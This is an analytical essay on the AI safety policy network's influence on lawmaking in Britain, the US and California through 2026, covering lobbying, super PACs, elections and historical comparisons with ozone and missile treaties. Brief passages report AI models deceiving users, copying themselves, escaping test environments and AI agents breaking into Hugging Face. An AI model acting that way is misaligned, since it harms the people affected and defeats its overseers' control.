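The number of organisations lobbying Congress on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 462 in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *The public doesn’t care about your tech policy and that’s a problem*. Most of the newcomers probably cared more about issues such as copyright or government contracts than about catastrophic risks from AI, but some came to oppose the safety network directly. In 2026 the two sides spent about $27 million on a single congressional primary, roughly nine times what Open Philanthropy had paid for its first group of Washington fellows.

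Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes how this opposition began in 2024 as a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta. Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, some smaller start-ups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch joined in. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by frontier models and called for regulation. A year later he co-chaired the House task force on AI, and before legislating he wanted to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop". The lobbyists may have changed his mind, but the question was fair, and at the time the network could offer mostly arguments about systems that did not yet exist.

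### Did foundation money buy public fear?

In November 2025 David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to make Americans distrust the technology. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the safety movement who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict rules or a halt to advanced AI. Weiss-Blatt attributes much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. She names Open Philanthropy as by far the largest source. The foundation replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders of both parties took seriously.

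Weiss-Blatt is right that the organisations grew from the top down, since a handful of donors paid for most of the early ones. The $1 billion figure is also believable, but it includes money for studying the risk as well as publicising it, and grants for technical research do little to alarm voters.

Sacks's evidence that the money changed public opinion was a survey in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the two countries differ in far more than their foundations' spending. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, suggested a better test to Roytburg by looking at what people fear. He said they worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talked about. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction made people only slightly more concerned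 about it, which also counts against Sacks's claim.

### The attempts to override state laws

Sacks and his allies also wanted federal pre-emption, meaning a national measure that blocks state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican leaders were circulating similar language again by November. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out.

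Trump then acted alone, signing an order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had such laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the order depended on lawsuits and pressure.

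The pressure had mixed results. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act a week later, but in exchange for a weaker text, and Illinois passed a stricter law in 2026. In Utah, the White House pressed Republican legislator Doug Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he publicly defied the administration for months and then won his state Senate race.

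By the summer of 2026, supporters of pre-emption had to offer something in return. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft on 4 June that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page text would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Governors in California and New York had approved their own laws only in versions without compulsory audits. The federal draft therefore revived the network's most costly proposal in exchange for suspending the state laws it had supported.

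Labour unions and consumer groups objected to the bargain, House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group complained to Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but doubted that they would do so quickly. The Democrats won control of Congress in November. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the Democrats' victory could lead to a federal standard.

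### Two political funds

About six weeks after the Senate rejected pre-emption, a group of investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but may not coordinate with any candidate. The network wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. The network started with about $100 million and eventually raised more than $140 million.

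Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large reserve, punishing candidates who want to regulate the industry and rewarding allies in both parties. The reserve can influence legislators who never face an attack, if they believe one is possible.

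Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up a rival network, Public First, a few months later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections. But a gift that pays for an organisation's other work still leaves it more of its remaining money for campaigns.

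Adam Kovacevich, who runs the industry group Chamber of Progress, told *Fortune* that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state laws. He doubted that "any of this would have happened" without that support. If he is right, the network's legislative success in California helped to create its best-funded opponent. But funds favouring safety rules had outspent their opponents by late June, with nearly $28 million against $22 million, according to a count cited in Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

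### Bores, Wiener and the 2026 elections

Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act with Andrew Gounardes, was running for Congress in Manhattan when Leading the Future named him as its first target in November 2025. He was then far behind the leading candidates. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had given his campaign a useful boost. The fund later spent more than $8 million against him. Estimates of spending in his favour range from about $12 million to $19 million, partly because some count only Public First and others include every group on the safety side.

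Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, finishing second of five to another state legislator, Micah Lasher. The result is weak evidence of either fund's power, because observers had expected Lasher to win and he had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. The attacks may have lost Bores votes, but they also made him better known and brought him more than twice as much money as his opponents had spent. Nobody can tell from one result which effect was larger.

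The primary made even less difference to policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same agenda in Congress. Unlike Bores, he also wanted a moratorium on new data centres. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, suggested after the vote that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores.

The fund had also wanted to frighten other politicians. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told *Politico*, in *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, that the fund had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that few politicians feared. Carson called the loss a "tactical defeat" but a strategic victory. Calvin and Carson both had reason to say so, and Kovacevich replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". Better evidence comes from the other side, where a person familiar with Leading the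 Future's strategy told *Politico* that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's seat and will enter a House that his party controls. He defeated Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). AI money seems to have had little to do with his win, since *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) does not list the seat among the competitive races in which the two industries' funds had a stake.

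Leading the Future's largest expenditure in the general election was at least $4 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. White counts twelve competitive races in which crypto and AI funds had taken sides and a winner was clear by the next morning. The candidates they backed lost nine. This count is a poor measure of the effect of AI money, because much more of the money came from crypto, including more than $64 million in Ohio's Senate race alone. Many of these Republicans would also have lost in a strong year for Democrats, whoever paid for their adverts. Some of the Republicans backed by Public First lost too, though it helped Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who campaigned for AI rules, to unseat a Republican congressman in Colorado.

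The industry did better in contests that drew little attention. Wolffe (2026) found in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* that at least nine Democrats backed by technology companies won seats in California's legislature. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) reports that most of these candidates ran in safe Democratic districts, so many would have won anyway. The companies' support may still influence how they vote on the next frontier AI bill.

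AI funds spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to Stan. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the funds' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, which suggests the funds had already concluded that voters would hold the funds' backing against a candidate.

### Companies write their own bills

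Companies had influenced earlier laws mainly by commenting on other people's drafts, as Anthropic did with SB 1047. In 2026 Anthropic began to act as a policy entrepreneur itself. It had a proposal, money, more technical knowledge than most legislators, and employees with experience inside government, such as Matt Clifford.

On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates objected that it was weaker than the main bill before Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Outside evaluators would not have needed a licence to assess models. To block a model, the government would have had to persuade a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, which would be hard to prove before anyone had used it. The draft would also have overridden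 some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

A few weeks later Amodei published a stricter plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the laboratories, and wanted the government to be able to block dangerous training. A company with a much stronger new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

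The plan gave the government more power than the leaked draft did. The advocates' criticism may have contributed to this, but Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September, so he may have been working on the plan before the leak. Either way, campaigners who had once supplied the proposals were now trying to make a company's proposal stricter.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). A compulsory delay would slow Anthropic as well as its rivals, which counts against the charge. However, a rich company can bear inspectors and assessments more easily than a newcomer can. Legislators also have difficulty judging such a plan, because the companies it would regulate own much of the evidence about how fast AI is improving.

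OpenAI also moved in this direction, and by June it supported compulsory federal reviews of the most advanced models, although its president was a leading donor to Leading the Future, the fund that wanted light regulation. Carson told *Politico* that pressure from Public First had made OpenAI distance itself from the fund. He may be right, but the White House had become more interested in frontier models over the same months, which gave the company another reason.

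### From private advice to open campaigning

In 2023 the network mostly worked out of public view, as when Jeff Alstott of RAND quietly circulated his licensing plan in Congress. ControlAI, a campaign group that has concentrated on Britain, instead seeks politicians' public support. Since September 2024 its staff have been meeting members of both Houses of Parliament and asking them to sign a statement that AI could cause human extinction.

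The first MPs and aides to see ControlAI's text said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but the group kept the word. By its own count, more than 100 parliamentarians from all the main parties had signed by February 2026, and one of its advisers had given more than 140 briefings. The group believes that each public signature makes the next easier to get, because it shows other politicians that the subject is respectable. It also found that many members were surprised to learn that engineers do not program models to deceive users, and that developers do not know how to reliably prevent such deception.

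More than 100 signatories is a respectable number, but it is well under a tenth of the two Houses, and signing commits nobody to a particular law. ControlAI has since gone further and called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and peers have debated the idea. Narayan's claim that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence suggests that campaigners had made the demand hard to ignore. But the events of autumn 2026 had also put pressure on him, so the briefings were at most one cause.

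*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from the summer of 2026, argues for such work in general. Its author runs a think tank that briefs policymakers and admits an interest in the conclusion. The essay argues that many useful precautions, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, have been ready for years, but governments do not require them because few senior officials believe in the danger. American AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, by the essay's estimate, and funders consider it a waste to support a second group with the same message, although politicians rarely act on something they have heard only once.

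Some of its figures support the diagnosis. Of 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI, 518 mentioned cyber threats, 15 mentioned superintelligence and one mentioned an AI takeover. The author also counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, but only about three who would make some personal sacrifice to push for safety.

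The remedy is less certain. The author cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective methods of persuasion that political scientists have tested, changed attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. The author concludes that campaigners must repeat themselves, but the finding could equally suggest that conversation matters less than events, since attention to AI has jumped after ChatGPT, Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face. Open advocacy also risks turning AI into a party issue, though the author argues that this has already happened.

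### Is there a public behind them?

Polls show that most Americans view AI negatively. In an NBC News poll from March 2026, 57 per cent of voters thought its risks outweighed its benefits. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). A September Quinnipiac poll came closest to the network's own concern, with 73 per cent somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026).

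A question like Quinnipiac's names the threat and measures only whether it bothers people. Blue Rose Research instead had more than 6,000 people compare AI with other issues. Rogelberg reports that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue on the list but still ranked 29th of 39.

When voters acted on AI in 2026, it was mostly against data centres. They rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures in November, and Chow (2026) found in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about them had influenced several important races. People who object to a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills may vote for a candidate who also supports safety testing, but they have no particular reason to defend the testing if later legislation gives it up in exchange for cheaper power. The network has gained allies against the industry but not yet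 a following for its own programme. The focus on data centres also weakens Sacks's argument that foundations paid to spread fear of AI, because people who had taken up those fears would presumably have worried less about data centres.

### Has AI become a party issue?

The best evidence about legislators predates ChatGPT. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. About 65 per cent of respondents wanted to start regulating AI at once, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed about how to regulate it, with 67 per cent of Democrats but only 38 per cent of Republicans favouring formal government regulation. Most Republicans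 preferred looser oversight or leaving the matter to industry.

Only about 2 per cent of the legislators contacted replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. But four case studies of state laws suggest the same conclusion. In Idaho in 2019, a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial struggled when its supporters talked about racial bias. They dropped a requirement to prove that the software was unbiased, kept a duty to open it to public inspection, and won unanimous support. Illinois legislators from both parties agreed in 2019 that employers should tell applicants when AI analysed their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against making employers report applicants' race.

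Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for choosing which established policy field to attach a new issue to. An advocate can present the same software as a transparency issue, on which the parties have few fixed positions, or as a racial justice issue, on which they have many. The safety network did something similar by presenting AI risk as a matter of biological weapons and cyberattacks, which Republicans already took seriously.

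Two Colorado bills offer limited evidence that academics influence legislators. In 2021, a bill on insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote. Industry groups opposed civil rights and consumer organisations at the hearings, and no academic testified. The next year, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, and it won some Republican votes. The academics may explain those votes, but only two witnesses opposed this bill, whereas at least a dozen business groups had opposed the insurance bill or asked for radical changes. The survey provides stronger evidence, since legislators of both parties ranked academics second of seven groups to consult on AI's ethical and social effects, although Republicans gave academics less weight in general than Democrats did.

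Jacobson and colleagues conclude that there were fewer chances for cooperation as lobbying became more organised and proposals stricter. Frontier AI only partly fits that pattern. Both political funds have an arm for each party, Obernolte and Trahan wrote their draft together, and some of the most stubborn resistance to pre-emption has come from Republicans such as Fiefia. So far the sharper division is within the Republican Party, between its technology investors and its populists, which leaves experts with people to talk to on both sides.

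Safety experts may find their standing harder to protect than their access. The experts Haas described had authority because politicians did not regard them as another interest group, and in 2023 the network could still present itself that way to most of Congress. In 2026 Public First spent $600,000 to defeat Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat. His former colleagues have good reason to ask safety researchers who testify before them about their funding.

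## Comparing the cases: what the network caused and what lasted

People from the network were close to all four main decisions: Britain's taskforce, the Bletchley summit, President Biden's executive order and SB 1047. Haas warned that such presence proves little. Politicians might have done much the same without these advisers, or might have listened to them only because they had already made up their minds.

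### Two tests for a claim about causes

Political scientists often use process tracing to explain a single decision. They put the events in order and look for evidence that fits one explanation better than its rivals. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* sets out several tests for such evidence, two of which suit claims about influence.

A hoop test checks a condition that must hold for a claim to be true. If a campaigner changed a minister's mind, for example, the campaigner's argument must have reached the minister before the decision. The claim is false if it did not, and still unproven if it did, because other people may have reached the minister too. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain unless the claim were true, such as a draft by the campaigner that the minister adopted word for word. Finding such evidence nearly proves the claim, but failing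 to find it does much less to disprove it, because officials keep many documents secret and never write down many conversations.

Collier illustrates the tests with a Sherlock Holmes story about the death of a racehorse trainer. One suspect, an outsider, carried a possible murder weapon, so he stays under suspicion. But someone had put opium in the stable boy's curry, which only a member of the trainer's household could have done. This clears the outsider and implicates the household. Evidence in real politics is rarely that decisive. More often it consists of what Collier calls straws in the wind, which make a claim a little more or less likely.

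### Applying the tests

Ministers announced the taskforce before the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a pause, so the letter cannot have prompted it. Private advice could have come before the announcement, but the April 2023 plan was mainly about national capability and public services, which people worried about catastrophe would be unlikely to have asked for.

The claim that the network turned the taskforce towards safety remains plausible. Before Sunak announced the new direction in June, he had discussed existential threats with three company heads, and Nitarshan Rajkumar was already advising his technology secretary. However, no known note or testimony identifies whose argument persuaded Sunak. The evidence for the network's later role is much stronger, since the taskforce's own reports show that the network supplied much of its staff and research programme.

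Sunak announced the summit in the same weeks, so the same gap in the evidence affects the summit. Matt Clifford later told MPs why Sunak had chosen safety as the subject, but he was defending a decision he had helped to carry out. There is better evidence for the scientific report. Emran Mian testified that officials got to know Yoshua Bengio through the taskforce's advisory board. His testimony comes close to proving that one connection, because he was a senior official on the project and had no obvious reason to invent it.

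RAND confirmed that it had recommended some provisions of the executive order, at a time when it had good reason to play down its part, so it almost certainly contributed. Who wrote any particular clause, including the threshold of 10^26 operations, is still unclear because nobody has published the drafts. Senator Cruz observed that the order contained all six of Jeff Alstott's recommendations, but this is weak evidence of influence because Alstott testified so late in the drafting.

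The network was not responsible for the order as a whole. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes the order as the work of several communities, each with its own idea of safety, which is why the text covers both civil rights and biological weapons. The network had done little work on most of the order's subjects.

SB 1047 is the clearest case. The legislature's analysis lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor, and Scott Wiener has described the dinners at which AI researchers got him interested in the subject. The bill's supporters and its critic Dean Ball also agree that the sponsors shaped much of it, though they draw opposite conclusions. Encode and the Secure AI Project supported a New York bill with the same limits on computation and cost. Collier calls this kind of evidence an auxiliary outcome, a side effect one would expect if the explanation were right.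 It adds only a little here, because Alex Bores could have copied the published California bill without their help.

### Rival explanations

Several explanations can be true at once, because they may account for different parts of a decision. The release of ChatGPT best explains the timing. Parts of the network had existed for years but had helped pass very little legislation until the public could try the technology.

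Other governments reacted differently to ChatGPT. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked it for about four weeks over privacy. In July, China issued rules for generative AI that dealt largely with what chatbots could say. Haas recommended comparing governments that had a community of experts with governments that did not. This comparison suggests that ChatGPT made governments act without determining what they would worry about, though it is imperfect because the Italian authority could enforce only privacy law.

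Warnings from eminent scientists are harder to separate from the network's work. Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. This was about three weeks before Sunak met the company heads, so his warning could have influenced that meeting, while the Center for AI Safety's statement came too late to do so. Hinton had built his reputation long before the network had any money, and politicians would have noticed him without its help. But the network turned scattered warnings into a statement with hundreds of signatures, and its policy specialists had proposals ready for officials who took the warnings seriously, to which Hinton and Bengio lent an authority that the specialists lacked.

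Sunak also wanted a role for Britain after Brexit. The country no longer had a vote on the EU's AI Act, and its AI industry was far smaller than America's. A summit offered influence that did not depend on either. This explains well why Sunak wanted to host one and why he was in such a hurry, but it explains less well why he chose safety, because a summit on medicine or economic growth would also have brought world leaders to Britain. One advantage of safety was that no other government had claimed it. Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, whose politics differed from Sunak's, later used the institute to raise Britain's standing abroad too, so the motive was not unique to him.

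The companies' interests explain the limits of these measures better than they explain why politicians proposed them. If those interests were the main cause, the measures should have been easy for the companies to accept. That was true of the White House commitments of July 2023 and of the British testing agreements, which were voluntary and did not give the government the models' weights, but Google, Meta and OpenAI fought SB 1047.

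### Without the named people

Any estimate of what Ian Hogarth or Scott Wiener caused is a judgement, because nobody can rerun 2023 without them. It also depends on whether somebody similar would have taken their place.

Britain would almost certainly have created the taskforce without Hogarth, because ministers had committed to it before they had a chair. Sunak would probably have asked it for some work on safety after May, and he could have found another chair who agreed with him. But without Hogarth's contacts and the network's researchers, the work would have started more slowly. A team of ordinary civil servants might have spent its first year commissioning reports from universities and never tested whether models could copy themselves.

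Some kind of **summit** would likely have happened without the network too. The G7 leaders, including Sunak, had agreed at Hiroshima in May 2023 to begin their own talks on AI, and a House of Lords committee had proposed a London summit five years earlier. But the agenda would probably have been closer to that of the 2025 Paris meeting, where safety was one subject among several. Clifford and Jonathan Black also had only a few months to bring American and Chinese ministers together, and less capable negotiators might have failed. Bengio was the hardest person to replace. Another chair could have produced a scientific report, but few had the standing to keep it going as the purpose of the summits changed.

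Biden would have signed an executive order on AI without RAND or Ben Buchanan. His staff had published principles for AI in 2022, had obtained promises from companies in July 2023, and were under pressure from unions and civil rights groups. The order might even have included a duty to report safety tests, since the companies had already promised to share information about risks. The thresholds, especially the lower one for biological models, look like the work of specialists. Without those specialists, section 4 of the order would probably have been shorter and vaguer.

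Without the network, **SB 1047** would probably not have existed, because no other organisation was offering California legislators a bill on catastrophic risk. Without a bill to veto, Governor Newsom would have had less reason to appoint the experts whose report led to SB 53. Some state would presumably have acted anyway after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the sponsors and Wiener may have brought state regulation forward by a year or two. That is a substantial effect in a field that changes this quickly.

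### What remained in December 2026

| | UK taskforce | Bletchley summit | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Ministerial decision | Declaration and voluntary agreements | Presidential order | State bill |
| Key people | Hogarth, Clifford, Rajkumar, Leung | Sunak, Clifford, Black, Bengio | Reed, Buchanan, Matheny, Alstott | Wiener, Hendrycks, Calvin |
| Cost of reversal | Low in law, higher in lost staff and reputation | Low, since each host sets the agenda | Very low: one signature | A veto ended the bill, but only legislation or a court can undo its successors |
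| Rule | No legal right to test models | Never binding | Revoked in January 2025 | Narrower laws in California, New York and Illinois |
| Organisation | Larger, and renamed the AI Security Institute | Summits continue with an improvised secretariat, and the Safety Report continues | The testing office, founded separately, survives under its third name | None of its own |
| Agenda | Loss of control is again before the prime minister | Much broader than safety | Testing returned in 2026, mainly for cybersecurity | Compulsory audits returned in Illinois |
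| People in post | Hogarth chairs the institute and Leung is vice-chair | Bengio still chairs the report, while Sunak and Clifford work with Anthropic | Reed and Buchanan have left the White House | Wiener is going to Congress, and Calvin is at Encode |

How easily a measure could be reversed explains only part of this pattern. A British prime minister could have closed the institute about as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order. But Trump had promised his voters the repeal, while no party leader in Britain gained anything by attacking the institute. A weak legal basis puts a measure at risk mainly when somebody powerful wants it gone.

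SB 1047 never took effect, but it led to the firmest rules. Newsom's veto forced Wiener to look for a version that a governor would sign, which became law. Biden's order gave the network a rule immediately, without the bargaining that might have produced a more durable one. But the bargaining in California also removed the most demanding parts of SB 1047, so the comparison does not show that failure was the better strategy.

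HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the British institute in October, nearly twice its present annual budget. The same package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Scientists who depend on the lab may become the organised supporters that British safety policy has lacked. But they will also depend on the two companies, which could make them reluctant to criticise either one.

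The people in post are a less secure asset. When Jade Leung gave up her full-time jobs in September, the Cabinet Office said only that Burnham would appoint a new AI adviser "in due course".

### Missiles and ozone

Two older expert networks had early successes that ended differently. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits American arms controllers with the ideas behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They included strategists from RAND and physicists who had advised presidents. They argued that missile defences would make both superpowers less safe. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, it might be tempted to strike first, and the other side would build more missiles to get through. The American government used this reasoning in negotiations, and Soviet leaders came to accept it. The treaty allowed each side only a few defensive sites.

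This case resembles AI safety more closely than any other in Haas's collection. No two nuclear-armed states had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on theories and models. Jerome Wiesner, one of the physicists' allies, had directed the staff of a government study of civil and military defences in the 1950s. He later wrote that a calculation in the study had convinced him that no defence could spare Americans enormous losses.

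The treaty lasted 30 years. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States left the following June. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and Bush was more worried about missiles from smaller states such as North Korea. Experts had persuaded two governments that vulnerability was safer than defence, but that belief lacked strong political support in 2001. Companies that built missile defences and their allies in Congress had wanted for years to end the treaty's limits.

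Scientists have done better with the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit the gases, and they later agreed to phase them out. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), which draws on more than 35 interviews, Haas argues that a community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials affected the timing and strictness of the rules. They persuaded individuals and gained control of some of the channels through which governments made decisions. Their greatest success was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, because other governments and companies then had to adjust.

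### Doubts about the experts' role

Scholars disagree about how much of this the experts caused. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives companies a larger role. He accepts that new scientific findings mattered, but argues that governments could eliminate CFCs only as fast as industry could replace them. DuPont had spent about $70 million researching substitutes in the late 1970s. In 1986 it broke with the rest of the industry and supported international limits, and many observers suspected it hoped to lead the market for replacements. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so they had to rely on what the companies told them was feasible.

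Karen Litfin, who studied the same negotiations, objected to the idea that experts simply hand knowledge to politicians. A review on the India Environment Portal, *Science backs the politically correct*, summarises her view that knowledge and power shape each other, and that Haas's approach gives only a partial picture. *Knowledge, power and order in the construction of environmental politics* credits this kind of criticism with moving attention from the experts to the language in which people define a problem. In AI, for example, once governments had accepted the word "frontier", attention went to a few very large models and away from ordinary software already used to make decisions about people.

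In *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, Pielke rejects the familiar story that scientific consensus drove action on ozone. The dates give his view some support, since the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

The arms controllers also had unplanned help. In the late 1960s, residents of several American cities protested against plans to put missile sites near their homes, which helped turn missile defence into a political issue. Most did not subscribe to a theory of nuclear stability. The people who voted against data centres in 2026 have much the same relationship to AI safety researchers as these residents had to the arms controllers.

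These doubts reduce the experts' share of the credit but don't remove it, because companies had no reason to look for substitutes until scientists suggested that CFCs were dangerous.

### Why the ozone rules held

**Measurable evidence** is the most obvious difference. Once scientists knew where to look, any country with suitable instruments could check the loss of ozone over Antarctica. Before 1985, they had depended on models of the upper atmosphere, where at least 192 chemical reactions take place, and critics could always dispute the assumptions. In 2023 the AI safety network was in a similar position to the ozone scientists of 1974. The incidents of 2026 gave it some evidence, but weaker evidence than an ozone measurement, which records the damage itself. Experts still have to argue about what an escape from a test environment implies for more capable models.

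Industry also had substitutes to sell. A ban on CFCs created a market for other chemicals, and by 1989 DuPont was spending more than $45 million a year to find them. Anthropic has played a somewhat similar part by breaking with other developers to support regulation, but it sells the frontier models it warns about and has no safer product to replace them.

Falkner also gives a reason for caution about relying on industry. Chemical companies rapidly expanded production of a substitute called HCFC-22, although scientists warned as early as 1988 that it might soon prove unacceptable. The solution the companies preferred became the one used in practice. California took a comparable risk in SB 53 when it let developers write their own safety frameworks.

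Treaty law helped, but the missile treaty shows that it is not enough. Either superpower could leave that treaty with six months' notice and lose little except goodwill. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that left would face those restrictions. Its members can also tighten existing limits without negotiating a new treaty. According to *International ozone policies* (2012), rich countries had caused most of the damage, but developing countries still had to be won over, and the agreement included new ways to do this. The AI summits have produced no comparable bargain with countries that use AI but do not build frontier models.

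Finally, the ozone rules came to have **organised beneficiaries**. Companies that had invested in substitutes for the banned chemicals wanted governments to keep the ban. The missile treaty benefited whole populations, who could not see what they had gained and did not campaign to keep it. Most AI safety rules are closer to the missile treaty in this respect, although the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could become organised beneficiaries.

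### Did great-power competition sideline the network?

In *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the United States and China between 2015 and 2024, Kalish (2025) offers a less hopeful explanation of the network's difficulties. He argues that the AI safety community had many features of an epistemic community but could not gain lasting influence, because its aims conflicted with each state's pursuit of power. In the United States, early interest under Biden gave way to deregulation and a race to deploy AI. In China, the government endorsed ethical principles and involved experts in its institutions, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

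Several events of 2026 fit this account. When Trump postponed his order on AI and cybersecurity in May, he said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Many of the assessments his administration's testing office has published are of Chinese models. In September the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain, an ally.

By December, however, the American government was asking for more than Biden had. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that Trump's Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also describe three serious bills before Congress, each of which would create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a licence before release, as Alstott had proposed privately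 in 2023. None of the bills would override stronger state laws. Competition with China had not eased in the meantime, so it cannot by itself explain why the network lost influence in 2025.

Kalish's explanation also fits some defeats better than others. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after lobbying by investors and companies, in a state whose economy depended on them. Rivalry with China was at most a background argument in that dispute.

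China has also changed since the period Kalish studied. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, the government put more emphasis on AI for economic growth but began to speak more concretely about catastrophic risks. That February, China launched an association that describes itself as the counterpart of the British and American institutes. Such a body is easy to create, and its existence does not show that Chinese leaders follow its advice.

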